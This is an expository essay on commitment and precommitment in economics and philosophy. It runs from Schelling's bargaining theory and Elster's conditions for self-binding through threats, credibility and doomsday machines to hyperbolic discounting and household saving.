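# Commitment and Precommitment in Schelling's Game Theory and Behavioral Economics

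## What it means to bind oneself

Commitment and precommitment are steps people take to give up some of their later options, or attach a penalty to them, because they expect to do better that way. Writers on the subject usually begin with a story from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. When he does beg, they obey the order. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who begs to be released.

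An extra option can do harm if other people react to the options one has, or if one will later choose differently than one would now. The usual view of choice, that anyone who dislikes an option can ignore it, leaves out both cases. A general who burns the bridge behind his army gives up retreat so that the enemy will see this, expect a fight to the end, and perhaps withdraw. This is strategic commitment, an irreversible and visible step that fixes what one will do in order to change another party's choice. It has to be credible, meaning that the other party believes it because the person making it will have either a reason to act as announced or no choice. Ulysses had himself bound because he expected to want something later that he did not want at the time. He was not trying to influence the Sirens, who would have sung the same song had they known nothing of the ropes. Precommitment, or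 self-binding, means removing or penalising options that one expects to want later and now wishes to avoid.

Unlike a strategic commitment, a precommitment can work in complete secrecy. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960) describes a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand as "a needless surrender of flexibility".

### Where the terms come from

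Schelling, an American economist, gave "commitment" its strategic sense. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he traces the idea to graduate school and to some reviews of the founding work of game theory, though not to the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations for the US government. "An Essay on Bargaining" came out in 1956 and later became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Its central claim is that a negotiator's hold over an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

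The term "precommit" came from a different source at almost the same time. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) examines consumers who make a spending plan and later depart from it, although they have learned nothing new. Strotz attributed this to the discount function, the weight a person gives to a benefit or cost according to how far off it is. A consumer who foresees the problem may "precommit" to a plan, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for departing from it. Strotz believed that nobody had analysed the problem before, but took the article's epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses orders his crew to bind him.

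In *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook of game theory, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a would-be dieter who doubts his own resolve. He tells other people about the diet, or bets that he will keep to it, so that he will have more to lose by giving in. In 1960, in a chapter about threats between opponents, Schelling cited the dieter as someone using the same tactic against himself. He added the example of a smoker who removes the option of smoking by taking a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes.

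Schelling did little more with the remark until the mid-1970s. According to Fontaine (2024) in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, his work on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse then drew his attention to self-control, and he applied to it the tactics he had developed for international conflict. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) describes people who behave as if they had two selves, one wanting clean lungs and the other tobacco, "in continual contest for control".

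In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster credited Strotz and the psychologist George Ainslie with laying the foundations, and offered his own account as a first step towards a synthesis.

### Elster's conditions

Elster saw Ulysses as a model of imperfect rationality because Ulysses was weak and knew it. A fully rational man would not need the ropes, and one ruled by his desires would not think to ask for them. Elster defined binding oneself by five conditions, which Christina Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) quotes from the 1979 text. They are paraphrased below.

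1. A person carries out one decision now in order to make it more likely that they will carry out another one later. The purpose matters. A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home may smoke less that day, but she has not bound herself.
2. If the act changes the options open at the later time, the new set must not include the whole of the old one. Write F for the options the person would have had, and F′ for the options after the act. If F ⊆ F′, every old option is still there and the act does not count. This excludes ordinary saving, in which people give up something now to have more to choose from later.
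3. The act must set up some causal process in the world outside the person's head.
4. The early act must meet less inner resistance than the later one would have met without it. A chain-smoker who plans to build up willpower at the gym gains nothing if going to the gym takes as much willpower as quitting.
5. The act must be something the person does, and not something they merely fail to do. Elster's reason was that people who prefer not to leave a state would not necessarily have chosen to enter it, as with adults who keep to the morals their parents taught them. He admitted that the line between doing and omitting is hard to draw.

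A woman who wants to stop smoking clears every cigarette out of the house one morning when her craving is low. She acts for the right purpose, in the outside world, at a moment when it is easy. She can still smoke, but no longer at midnight without a trip to the shop. Rothwell at one point reads Elster as requiring that a proper bond remove the unwanted act itself. On that reading, only a stronger case from Elster's book would pass, a long walk in the mountains with no cigarettes available. But the condition as worded requires only that one of the old options be gone. A smoker who just stops buying cigarettes is harder to classify. Rothwell counts that as self-binding, although it looks like an omission.

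Suppose instead that she tells her friends she has quit. In Elster's example, she can still smoke, but not "without any sarcastic comments". Elster therefore treats an option as an act together with its consequences, so a penalty changes the set of options just as a locked door does. He thought that changing the rewards in this way was among the most important strategies in everyday life, because making an act physically impossible is usually unfeasible or costs too much. Whether telling friends counts as binding oneself depends on Elster's exact wording. Bruno Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, restates the condition so that the later options must be a proper subset of the original ones. Telling friends would then fail the condition if smoking under mockery is a new option that replaces smoking in peace.

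The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that no causal mechanism is at work when a drinker hands his car keys to a friend for the evening, because the arrangement depends on the friend's judgement, which the drinker does not control. Rothwell answers that the drinker wanted to lose control at midnight. This seems right, since Ulysses also relied on other people, who had to decide to keep tightening the ropes while he pleaded with them.

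If the woman only resolves to quit, she changes nothing outside her own mind, and for Elster she has not bound herself. He called such resolutions "decisions to decide". He did not think they were always hopeless, but the people who most need them are those whose earlier resolutions have failed, and for them "present failure will predict future failure". Strotz had already noticed that resolutions often put off the unpleasant part, as in sentences that begin "I resolve, starting next".

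### Whether a decision can bind by itself

Some philosophers think that Elster gave up on resolutions too quickly. In Verbeek's example, Ulysses works in an office in Troy and walks home to the suburb of Ithaca past a bar called the Sirens. He now prefers dinner with Penelope and a good night's sleep, but he foresees that when his friends call to him from the bar, he will come to prefer their company without having lost his reason. Elster would advise him to take another street. Verbeek calls this causal commitment and thinks it leaves something out, because having decided to go home seems to be in itself a reason for going home.

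The argument starts from Michael Bratman's theory of plans. People have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, so they settle some questions in advance. This only works if a plan stays settled until something new comes to light. Ulysses learns nothing new outside the bar, since he foresaw even his own change of preference, so he has no grounds to reconsider. Verbeek argues that his earlier preference should outrank the later one because he has reason to distrust the judgement he will make at the door of the bar. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls revolting, but expects to think otherwise at sixteen, has no such reason. He can foresee a real change in what is good for him, so he should not bind himself against it.

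Critics object that if deciding to do something gives one a reason to do it, people can create reasons at will, which they call bootstrapping. To avoid this problem, John Broome proposed that a decision creates no reason, only a requirement either to act on it or to revoke it. Verbeek thinks this leaves Ulysses too free to revoke his decision, and replies with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin, heads for Peter and tails for Jane, and it lands tails. Fairness now favours Jane, but it would have favoured Peter if the mother had assigned the sides the other way round, so her decision created a reason. Verbeek concludes that bootstrapping happens and is less objectionable than the critics suppose. The example is a good one, but the reason it creates depends on fairness between two children, and it is less obvious that a man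 who changes his mind about his own evening wrongs anybody.

Chrisoula Andreou takes a similar line in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, where resoluteness is a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what one currently prefers. If rational people are capable of it, paying to penalise or remove the alternatives may be "a needlessly roundabout route", and only the irrationally irresolute would need outside devices. Andreou adds that suitable devices can be hard to find or set up, and that a procrastinator may put off arranging one just as he puts off the work. His failure to use one is therefore poor evidence that he does not care.

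Much of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Verbeek reports that, for Elster, to prefer one thing to another just is to choose it when offered both. If so, nobody can act against a present preference, and only a change in the options will alter what a person does. Verbeek and Andreou take preferences to be comparative judgements, which people can hold without acting on them. This makes resolve possible but doesn't guarantee that it will hold, and Verbeek accepts that someone who expects to be unable to act on a decision should take causal measures. Elster's advice therefore still applies to someone like a smoker who has already broken ten resolutions to quit.

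### Constitutions, and Elster's second thoughts

In the 1979 book, Elster also extended self-binding from individuals to whole societies. In 1871, the American politician John Potter Stockton had already described constitutions as "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". In one short passage, Elster suggested that regular elections could be the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness.

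In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) retracted much of this. He credited his change of mind to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He observed that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

Rothwell sets out the two reasons the later book gives for the change. First, the people who write a constitution constrain their successors, who had no say in it. Within one person, some part can plan ahead and restrain the impulsive parts, but Elster writes that "Society has neither an ego nor an id," and no group in it has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest. Second, a constitution may not bind at all. An individual can ask someone else to enforce a constraint, whereas a society has no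 outside enforcer except bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can only make the consequences of a breach worse. Framers who allow for amendment, so that the constitution does not become a suicide pact, also make it less able to prevent self-destructive decisions.

Rothwell thinks the retreat went too far, and points out that by Elster's own account of telling one's friends, a bond need not make anything impossible. That is a fair reply to the worry that constitutions do not bind, because a slow and difficult amendment procedure also discourages change without preventing it. Rothwell answers Seip's remark less successfully, by arguing that people can have commitments they never chose. That may well be true, but such commitments are not self-binding in the sense that Ulysses illustrates.

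Elster's 2000 preface also mentions that people sometimes precommit against anger and at other times, to get their way, precommit to anger. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment, a division that largely matches the one between Schelling's negotiator and Strotz's consumer. The article also discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a "cold" decision made to forestall "hot" ones later. Ulysses fits that description, but a negotiator who works himself into a rage so that the other side will give way does not, because his cold decision is meant to bring on anger.

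## Commitment against an opponent

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this and would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Both prefer any price in between to no deal, and each knows that the other would give way if he had to. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that this leaves the price open, because at any figure at least one of them would have been willing to concede more.

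The buyer now makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000. At any higher price, the forfeit would bring his total cost above $21,000, which is more than the $20,000 the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the contract and truthfully say that he will not go above $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

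The forfeit has to be large enough. With only $3,000 at stake, the buyer would still pay up to $17,000, and a seller who worked this out could hold out for nearly that much. After forfeiting the $3,000, the buyer would gain almost nothing from the purchase. In chapter 5 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling points out more generally that a penalty too small to change what someone will do is only a self-imposed loss.

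The bet must also be irrevocable, and this one may not be. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he has reason to accept, say, $100 from the seller to release the buyer. If he hesitates, the seller can threaten to sell at that price. Once he signs the release, the buyer and seller are back where they started. Schelling argues that most such contracts only move the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. A buyer who bets with many people makes it harder for the seller to get a release from all of them.

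The seller must also know about the bet. Otherwise, he may hold out for $18,000, believing the buyer will eventually agree. The buyer can't, so they lose a sale that both wanted.

Finally, the buyer has to commit before the seller does. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Whoever says them first gets his price, $16,000 for the buyer or $19,000 for the seller. But if the two bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer once he signs it, both may sign incompatible commitments before either letter arrives, and there is no sale. A bargainer then has an advantage if he can't receive mail and the other side knows it, because no message can deter him from signing.

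### Ways to commit

Few people can place an enforceable bet on the price of a house, but there are other ways to give up the freedom to retreat, the oldest of which is to burn the bridge behind oneself. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) analyzes a crisis in which two states each choose whether to escalate. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. The game has several equilibria, or combinations of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the one Slantchev finds most reasonable, each side escalates with probability 1/5, both escalate in 4 percent of cases, and each side's expected payoff is −0.2. If one state first burns its bridge in full view of the other, so that it can only escalate, the other does best to back down and lose 1 instead of 5, and the first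 state gains 1.

Slantchev also cites Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers would have to fight. This example differs slightly because Cortés was influencing his own men as well as the enemy. One should, however, leave an opponent's bridges standing. By this reasoning, the Trojans in the *Iliad* were wrong to try to burn the ships that the Greeks could have taken home.

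A negotiator can also send an agent with fixed instructions. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot offer more. Some agents help because their incentives differ from those of the people they represent. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents.

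Negotiators can also commit themselves without an agent by staking their reputation. A union that bargains with many employers can claim that backing down once would hurt it in other negotiations, but an employer with a single plant cannot. The tactic works only if people know both what the union first demanded and what it finally accepted, so an employer can press for secret talks or offer fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. Union leaders sometimes persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2 an hour, and then cannot accept $1.60 even if they want to. Schelling adds that observers can seldom tell whether negotiators do this deliberately or by accident.

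### Threats, promises and warnings

In the bet on the house, the buyer commits to an action regardless of what the seller does, which Schelling treats as equivalent to moving first. A threat instead commits a person to respond to someone else's act in a way he would not want to once the act was done. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may wonder whether he means it.

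A promise commits a person to something that the other party welcomes. Schelling found promises hard to define exactly, and thought a better definition might be a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. A witness to a crime would like to be able to promise silence to a criminal who might otherwise kill him, but it is hard to see who would enforce the promise. Threats often need an accompanying promise. For example, a spy who fears relentless pursuit has no reason to come forward unless he also expects immunity.

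Slantchev notes that someone who makes a promise loses something when it succeeds, because he has to keep it, while someone who makes a threat loses something only when it fails. An overgenerous promise therefore wastes money, but the maker of an oversized threat may lose nothing if it works. A threat does not have to hurt its target more than the person who makes it, although Luce and Raiffa had supposed that it did. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to smash an old car with his new one. The driver of the new car has more to lose, but his threat will work if the other driver believes it.

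### The credibility problem

A small invented game shows why the other driver might not. A challenger is deciding whether to enter a market where a defender is the only seller. If it enters, the defender can yield and share the market, or fight a ruinous price war.

| Outcome | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Challenger enters, defender yields | 1 | 1 |
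| Challenger enters, defender fights | −5 | −5 |

The defender wants to keep the challenger out by announcing that it will fight. But once the challenger is in, the defender gets −5 from fighting and 1 from yielding. The challenger knows this, so it ignores the announcement and enters.

The announcement is nevertheless part of an equilibrium. If the defender plans to fight, the challenger does best to stay out, and if the challenger stays out, the defender loses nothing by planning to fight. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which game theorists now call subgame perfection. The players' strategies must be best replies to each other from every point at which the rest of play can be treated as a game of its own, including points the players do not expect to reach. The plan to fight fails this test because, once the challenger has entered, the defender does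 better to yield. The only equilibrium that passes is the one in which the challenger enters and the defender yields.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recalls that game theorists had usually followed John von Neumann in reducing a game to a single simultaneous choice of plans, which tends to hide the moment when a player must decide whether to carry out a threat. At the end of a 1964 paper, Selten remarked that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, and that the cooperative theory of the time assumed them away.

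The defender can deter the challenger by posting a bond of more than 6, which it will forfeit if it yields. Yielding would then leave it with less than −5, so it would fight, and the challenger stays out. The defender keeps its 2 and never loses the bond. But somebody has to enforce the bond, and Myerson observes that relying on the courts only shifts the question to why officials carry out their duties.

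He answers that people stake their relationships. In one of his examples, two players meet twice. In the first round, each gets 30 if both are friendly, but a player who is aggressive toward a friendly partner gets 50. In the second round, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, and each does best to match the other. Suppose they both expect a friendly second round only if the first was friendly. Then a player who gains 20 by being aggressive in the first round loses 30 in the second. The threat of an aggressive second round is credible because a player who expects aggression does best to be aggressive too. The threat would not deter aggression in the first round if the second round had only one equilibrium.

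### The doomsday machine

A defender who might hesitate to retaliate can leave the decision to a machine. The American strategist Herman Kahn described the extreme version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He supposed that, for perhaps $10 billion, engineers could build a device deep underground that would destroy all human life, and connect it by computer to sensors across the United States. The device would go off if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, it would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack. The closest example in Schelling's essay is a man who visibly carries explosives that will kill both him and anyone who attacks him. He may deter an assault better than he would if he kept any control over the explosives.

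Such a device deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recalls in an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Stanley Kubrick borrowed the idea for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but has not yet revealed it when a rogue American commander sends bombers to attack. Because the machine is secret, it cannot deter the attack, but it still destroys everyone when it goes off. According to Slantchev, Nikita Khrushchev did tell the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically in a military clash over Berlin, but they had only his word for it.

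A machine can also fire by mistake. Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. In the market game, suppose the defender installs a machine that always fights after entry, but also starts the price war by accident with probability q when the challenger has stayed out. If the challenger stays out, the defender's expected payoff is 2(1 − q) − 5q, or 2 − 7q. Without the machine the defender would get 1, so the machine is worth installing only if q is below 1/7.

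That limit falls quickly as the disaster gets worse. If the price war cost the defender 100 instead of 5, the machine would be worth having only if q were below 1/102. The larger loss isn't needed to deter the challenger, since a loss of 5 was already enough to keep it out. Kahn's machine, which kills everyone, has the same fault to an extreme degree.

Kahn did not want anyone to build the doomsday machine. According to the Hudson Institute, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on the first four. In a passage quoted on Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* page, he calls it "totally unsatisfactory" because a failure would kill too many people too automatically.

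### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's alternative is to threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. Suppose that entry leads to a price war with probability r, and that otherwise the defender yields. The challenger's expected payoff from entering is then (1 − r) − 5r, or 1 − 6r. This is negative when r exceeds 1/6, so a risk of about 17 percent is enough to keep the challenger out.

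The smaller threat also does less damage if it fails. Suppose the challenger enters regardless with probability P, perhaps because it never received the message. A defender bound to fight expects a payoff of 2 − 7P, which exceeds the 1 it would get with no threat only if P is below 1/7. A defender bound to a one-in-six risk of fighting expects about 0 after entry and 2(1 − P) overall, so its threat is worth making if P is below about 1/2. Schelling derives a similar result for threats that are carried out by accident, assuming that a watchdog more inclined to bite burglars is also more inclined to bite passers-by.

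The defender cannot achieve this by saying that it may fight. If it keeps the choice, the challenger will expect it to yield, because it prefers yielding to fighting. The risk has to come from something that the defender does not fully control. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, Schelling found that risk in false alarms, misunderstandings and hasty decisions. The Soviet government might doubt that the United States would choose all-out war in response to a small advance, but it could not be sure that the two governments would manage to avoid one.

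Schelling's everyday example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other has reason to pick up the oars. Schelling's ideal device would be a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day and starts a war if the wrong number comes up. The owner tells the enemy that the box will run until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it. With a daily risk of 1 percent, the chance of war within thirty days is about 26 percent. The enemy has reason to comply soon, and the owner has reason to set the daily risk low because he faces it too.

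Schelling understood brinkmanship in the same way. He argued that the brink of war is a slope that gets steeper, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Nobody on the slope knows exactly how likely they are to slip.

A defender who makes a threat that leaves something to chance must still commit to it. Once the challenger has entered, going through with the one-in-six risk gives the defender an expected payoff of 0, while yielding gives 1. The defender must therefore bind itself to an expected loss of 1, instead of 6. Schelling also concedes that if the person who starts the danger can stop it, the opponent may hold firm and wait for him to lose his nerve. The arithmetic also assumes that both sides know the risk, r. In a real crisis they can only guess, so someone who means to run a risk of 1/6 may be running one of 1/2.

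### When the opponent sees the move imperfectly

So far the opponent has either seen the commitment or missed it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the opponent's observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a game that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used to test the result. Each player picks S or C, and the payoffs are in German marks, with the first mover's listed first.

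| | Second mover picks S | Second mover picks C |
|---|---:|---:|
| First mover picks S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| First mover picks C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The second mover does best by matching the first mover's choice. If he can see that choice, she picks S and gets 4.80, since C would bring her only 3.20. Suppose instead that he gets a report of her choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If he is certain that she picks S, he will treat any report of C as an error and pick S anyway. She could then pick C and get 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which she is certain to pick S. There can be one in which she is certain to pick C, because he would ignore any report of S and she would gain nothing by choosing it. In that equilibrium she gets only 3.20, however rare the errors are.

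Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showing that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies, in which players do not randomise. With 1 percent noise, the game has another equilibrium in which the first mover picks S 99 percent of the time and C the rest. A report of C is then as likely to be true as false, so the second mover can no longer dismiss it. He always picks S after a report of S, and picks it about 49 percent of the time after a report of C. The first mover gets roughly 4.78, nearly as much as with perfect observation, and the difference approaches zero as the noise does.

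Later theory mostly supports the reply. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that in almost all games of this type, with any number of players, at least one subgame-perfect outcome survives a little noise. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second mover can pay for a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

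Huck and Müller had groups of 40 economics students play the game in pairs for five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1 percent noise, 13 of the 20 first movers picked S in the first round and 19 did in the last. With 10 percent noise, only 7 picked S in the first round, which is closer to Bagwell's prediction, but 14 did in the last. In an extra ten-round session with 10 percent noise, 9 of 11 first movers picked S in each of the last three rounds. Second movers mostly acted as if the report were accurate, and first movers learned to expect this. The groups were small, and each player had only two choices. Huck and Müller thought that with more choices, as in a market where firms can set any quantity, first movers might keep only part of their advantage.

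## Commitment against one's later self

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a known period. He has no opponent, and departs from his plan only because of how he weights future dates. Strotz worked out which weights would let the consumer keep to his plan.

### When a plan survives

People may value a future pleasure according to its date or how far away it is. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on September 26. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, it matters equally no matter how far away it is. If he cares less about it only because it is months away, he will care more as it gets closer, so only weighting by distance can make him change his plan.

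Let λ(t) be the weight on something t years away, with λ(0) = 1. A consumer who decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). When 1957 arrives, those two years are zero and one year away, so he compares λ(0) with λ(1). He will confirm the plan only if the ratio is still the same, which requires λ(2)/λ(1) = λ(1)/λ(0). The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring years, so each weight must be the same fraction, k, of the one before it, which gives λ(t) = k^t.

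Economists call this exponential discounting. Even an impatient consumer with k = 0.5, who cares half as much about next year as about this one, never revises his plan. But suppose he gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4. In 1956 he values 1958 at 80 percent of 1957, but when 1957 arrives he values 1958 at only 50 percent, so he spends more that year than he had planned. Economists call this time inconsistency, because what he wants for a given date changes when the date arrives, even though he has learned nothing new.

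Strotz supposed that the weight most people give to future satisfaction falls steeply at first and more gently later. He noticed that the US Army gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which suited men who wanted the security of army life but not right away.

Strotz saw two remedies. A person can precommit, as Strotz did when he took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used. Christmas savings clubs, which often paid poor returns, serve the same purpose. Schelling later remarked that ordinary accounts protect savers against robbery and insolvency, but not against themselves. Strotz's second remedy was consistent planning, in which a person chooses the best plan among those he will actually carry out.

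Strotz got the mathematics of consistent planning wrong. He concluded that the planner should discount exponentially, at the rate his true weights fall at the present moment. But he derived this by letting the planner rearrange spending only within a very short interval, with the total for that interval fixed. In 1968 the economist Robert Pollak corrected the solution. The planner also chooses how much to leave for later, so he has to start from the last decision and work backwards, allowing at each step for what his later self will do with the money.

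Under the corrected method, foreseeing one's own inconsistency may, surprisingly, do no good without a means of commitment. Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three years, with logarithmic utility and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on the three years. A naive person, who does not foresee her inconsistency, plans to spend 50, 25 and 25. A year later she has 50 left, but she now gives the current year twice the weight of the next, so she spends 33 and leaves 17. A sophisticated person foresees this but also spends 50 in the first year. Pollak proved that the two always save the same amount when utility is logarithmic, and *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends the comparison to other utility functions. With square-root utility, the naive person spends about 67 in the first year and the sophisticated one about 69, because she sees less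 point in saving money that her later self will spend too quickly.

### Pigeons and hyperbolas

Psychologists found similar reversals in animals. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons either two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds almost always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier decision between two options with the same delay. One led to the original choice, and the other led only to the larger reward. When the delay was short, the birds kept the choice open and then took the smaller reward, but when it was long, they picked the option that ruled out the smaller reward.

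George Ainslie's *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974) reports experiments in which pigeons received a small immediate reward if they pecked a key and a larger, later one if they didn't. Most pecked it on more than 95 percent of trials. When pecking a different key beforehand would stop the tempting key from becoming available, only three of the ten birds consistently did so. Those three left the earlier key alone when pecking it had no such effect. The experiments show that a preference for commitment can arise without any human reasoning about resolutions or character, although waiting a few seconds for grain is very different from saving for retirement.

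A hyperbola fits this behaviour. Suppose a pigeon weights a reward t seconds away by 1/(1 + t). Two seconds of grain available immediately are then worth 2, and four seconds of grain available after a four-second delay are worth 4/5. Ten seconds earlier, the values are 2/11 and 4/15, so the pigeon prefers the larger reward. Its preference switches when the smaller reward is three seconds away. With exponential weights it would never switch, because delaying both rewards equally would shrink their values in the same proportion.

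Because hyperbolas are awkward to use in economic models, the American economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), gave the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Pollak and Edmund Phelps had used the same pattern for altruism between generations. The factor δ is exponential discounting. The factor β, when it is below 1, produces present bias, an extra weight on the present over all later periods. The relative weight of two future periods depends only on δ, but once the earlier one becomes the present, it depends on β too.

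### A chore and a fine

If β = 0.5 and δ = 1, anything not immediate counts half. A chore next period takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 8 the period after. Today it is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1, so the person wants to do it. When it falls due, the effort counts in full but the benefit still counts half, so the chore is worth (0.5 × 8) − 6 = −2 and she skips it.

Suppose she can agree today to a fine of 3, charged as soon as she skips the chore. When the chore falls due, she will choose between −2 for doing it and −3 for paying the fine, so she will do it. Any fine above 2 would work, and she would never pay it. If she is sophisticated, she should accept.

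The answer changes if the cost may turn out to be 12 instead of 6. Doing the chore on the day would then be worth −8, so she would rather pay a fine of 3. A fine of 10 would make her do the chore, although at that cost it is not worth doing even from today's point of view.

| Fine for skipping | Today's value if the cost is 6 | Today's value if the cost is 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 (skips) | 0 (skips) |
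| 3 | +1 (does the chore) | −1.5 (skips and pays) |
| 10 | +1 (does the chore) | −2 (does the chore) |

If the higher cost has probability π, the fine of 3 is worth (1 − π) − 1.5π, or 1 − 2.5π, so she should accept it only when π is below 0.4. The fine of 10 is worth 1 − 3π, so she should accept it only when π is below 1/3. Even the smallest fine that works, just over 2, is worth accepting only when π is below about 1/2.

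Strotz thought the rarity of precommitment needed explaining more than its existence. He attributed this rarity to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to pay to keep their options open.

Commitment can also backfire when a person misjudges her own present bias. Suppose her true β is 0.5, but she expects it to be 0.7 when the chore falls due. She is partially naive, because she knows she has present bias but underestimates it. She expects the chore, at its normal cost of 6, to be worth 0.7 × 8 − 6, or −0.4, on the day. A fine of 1 therefore looks sufficient, and it looks safer than a larger one in case something goes wrong, so she accepts it. On the day, the chore is worth −2 and the fine is only 1, so she skips the chore and pays. She ends up worse off than a fully naive person, who would have seen no need for a fine and skipped the chore without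 paying one.

### The goose that laid golden eggs

Laibson applied the same weights to household saving. He compared pensions and houses to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they bring large benefits over time but lose much of their value if the owner tries to cash them in all at once. By his count, such illiquid assets made up over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994.

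In his model, a sophisticated consumer has two assets that pay the same return. She can spend the liquid one at any time, but selling the illiquid one or borrowing against it takes one period. Each period she therefore decides how much cash her next self will have. She makes this decision patiently because β applies equally to next period and all later ones.

The commitment is imperfect because she cannot keep next period's wages from her next self. Laibson rules out a contract that would force her to save them. American courts compensate for losses but do not enforce penalties meant only to make people keep their word, and nobody else loses anything if she fails to save.

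In equilibrium the consumer spends all the cash she has each period, so her consumption follows her income even if she is rich. In one of Laibson's examples, income alternates between high and low years and the consumer owns assets worth about three years' income. She sells some of them to supplement her income in the low years, but a predictable 10 percent change in income still comes with a change of about 4 percent in consumption. She would also spend all of a small cash bonus at once, but none of a small rise in the value of her illiquid assets.

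Instant credit defeats this arrangement, since she can borrow against the house and spend the money the same day. Laibson calculated that, with β = 0.6, instant credit would reduce the economy's capital from 3.0 to 2.7 times annual output. The consumer would need a one-off payment of about 9 percent of a year's output to accept the change. If β were close enough to zero, she would welcome instant credit because it would let her spend nearly everything now. The calculation leaves out emergencies, when quick borrowing is useful.

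Laibson thought this might help explain why Americans were saving less. The share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 percent in 1970 to 54 percent in 1989. Personal saving averaged 7.3 percent of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3 percent over the next ten years. The saving rate kept falling until the mid-2000s and recovered after the 2008 financial crisis, when credit cards were still common but borrowing against a house had become harder. This pattern fits the model, but house prices and fear of unemployment also changed during those years, so the saving rate alone cannot show whether the model is right.

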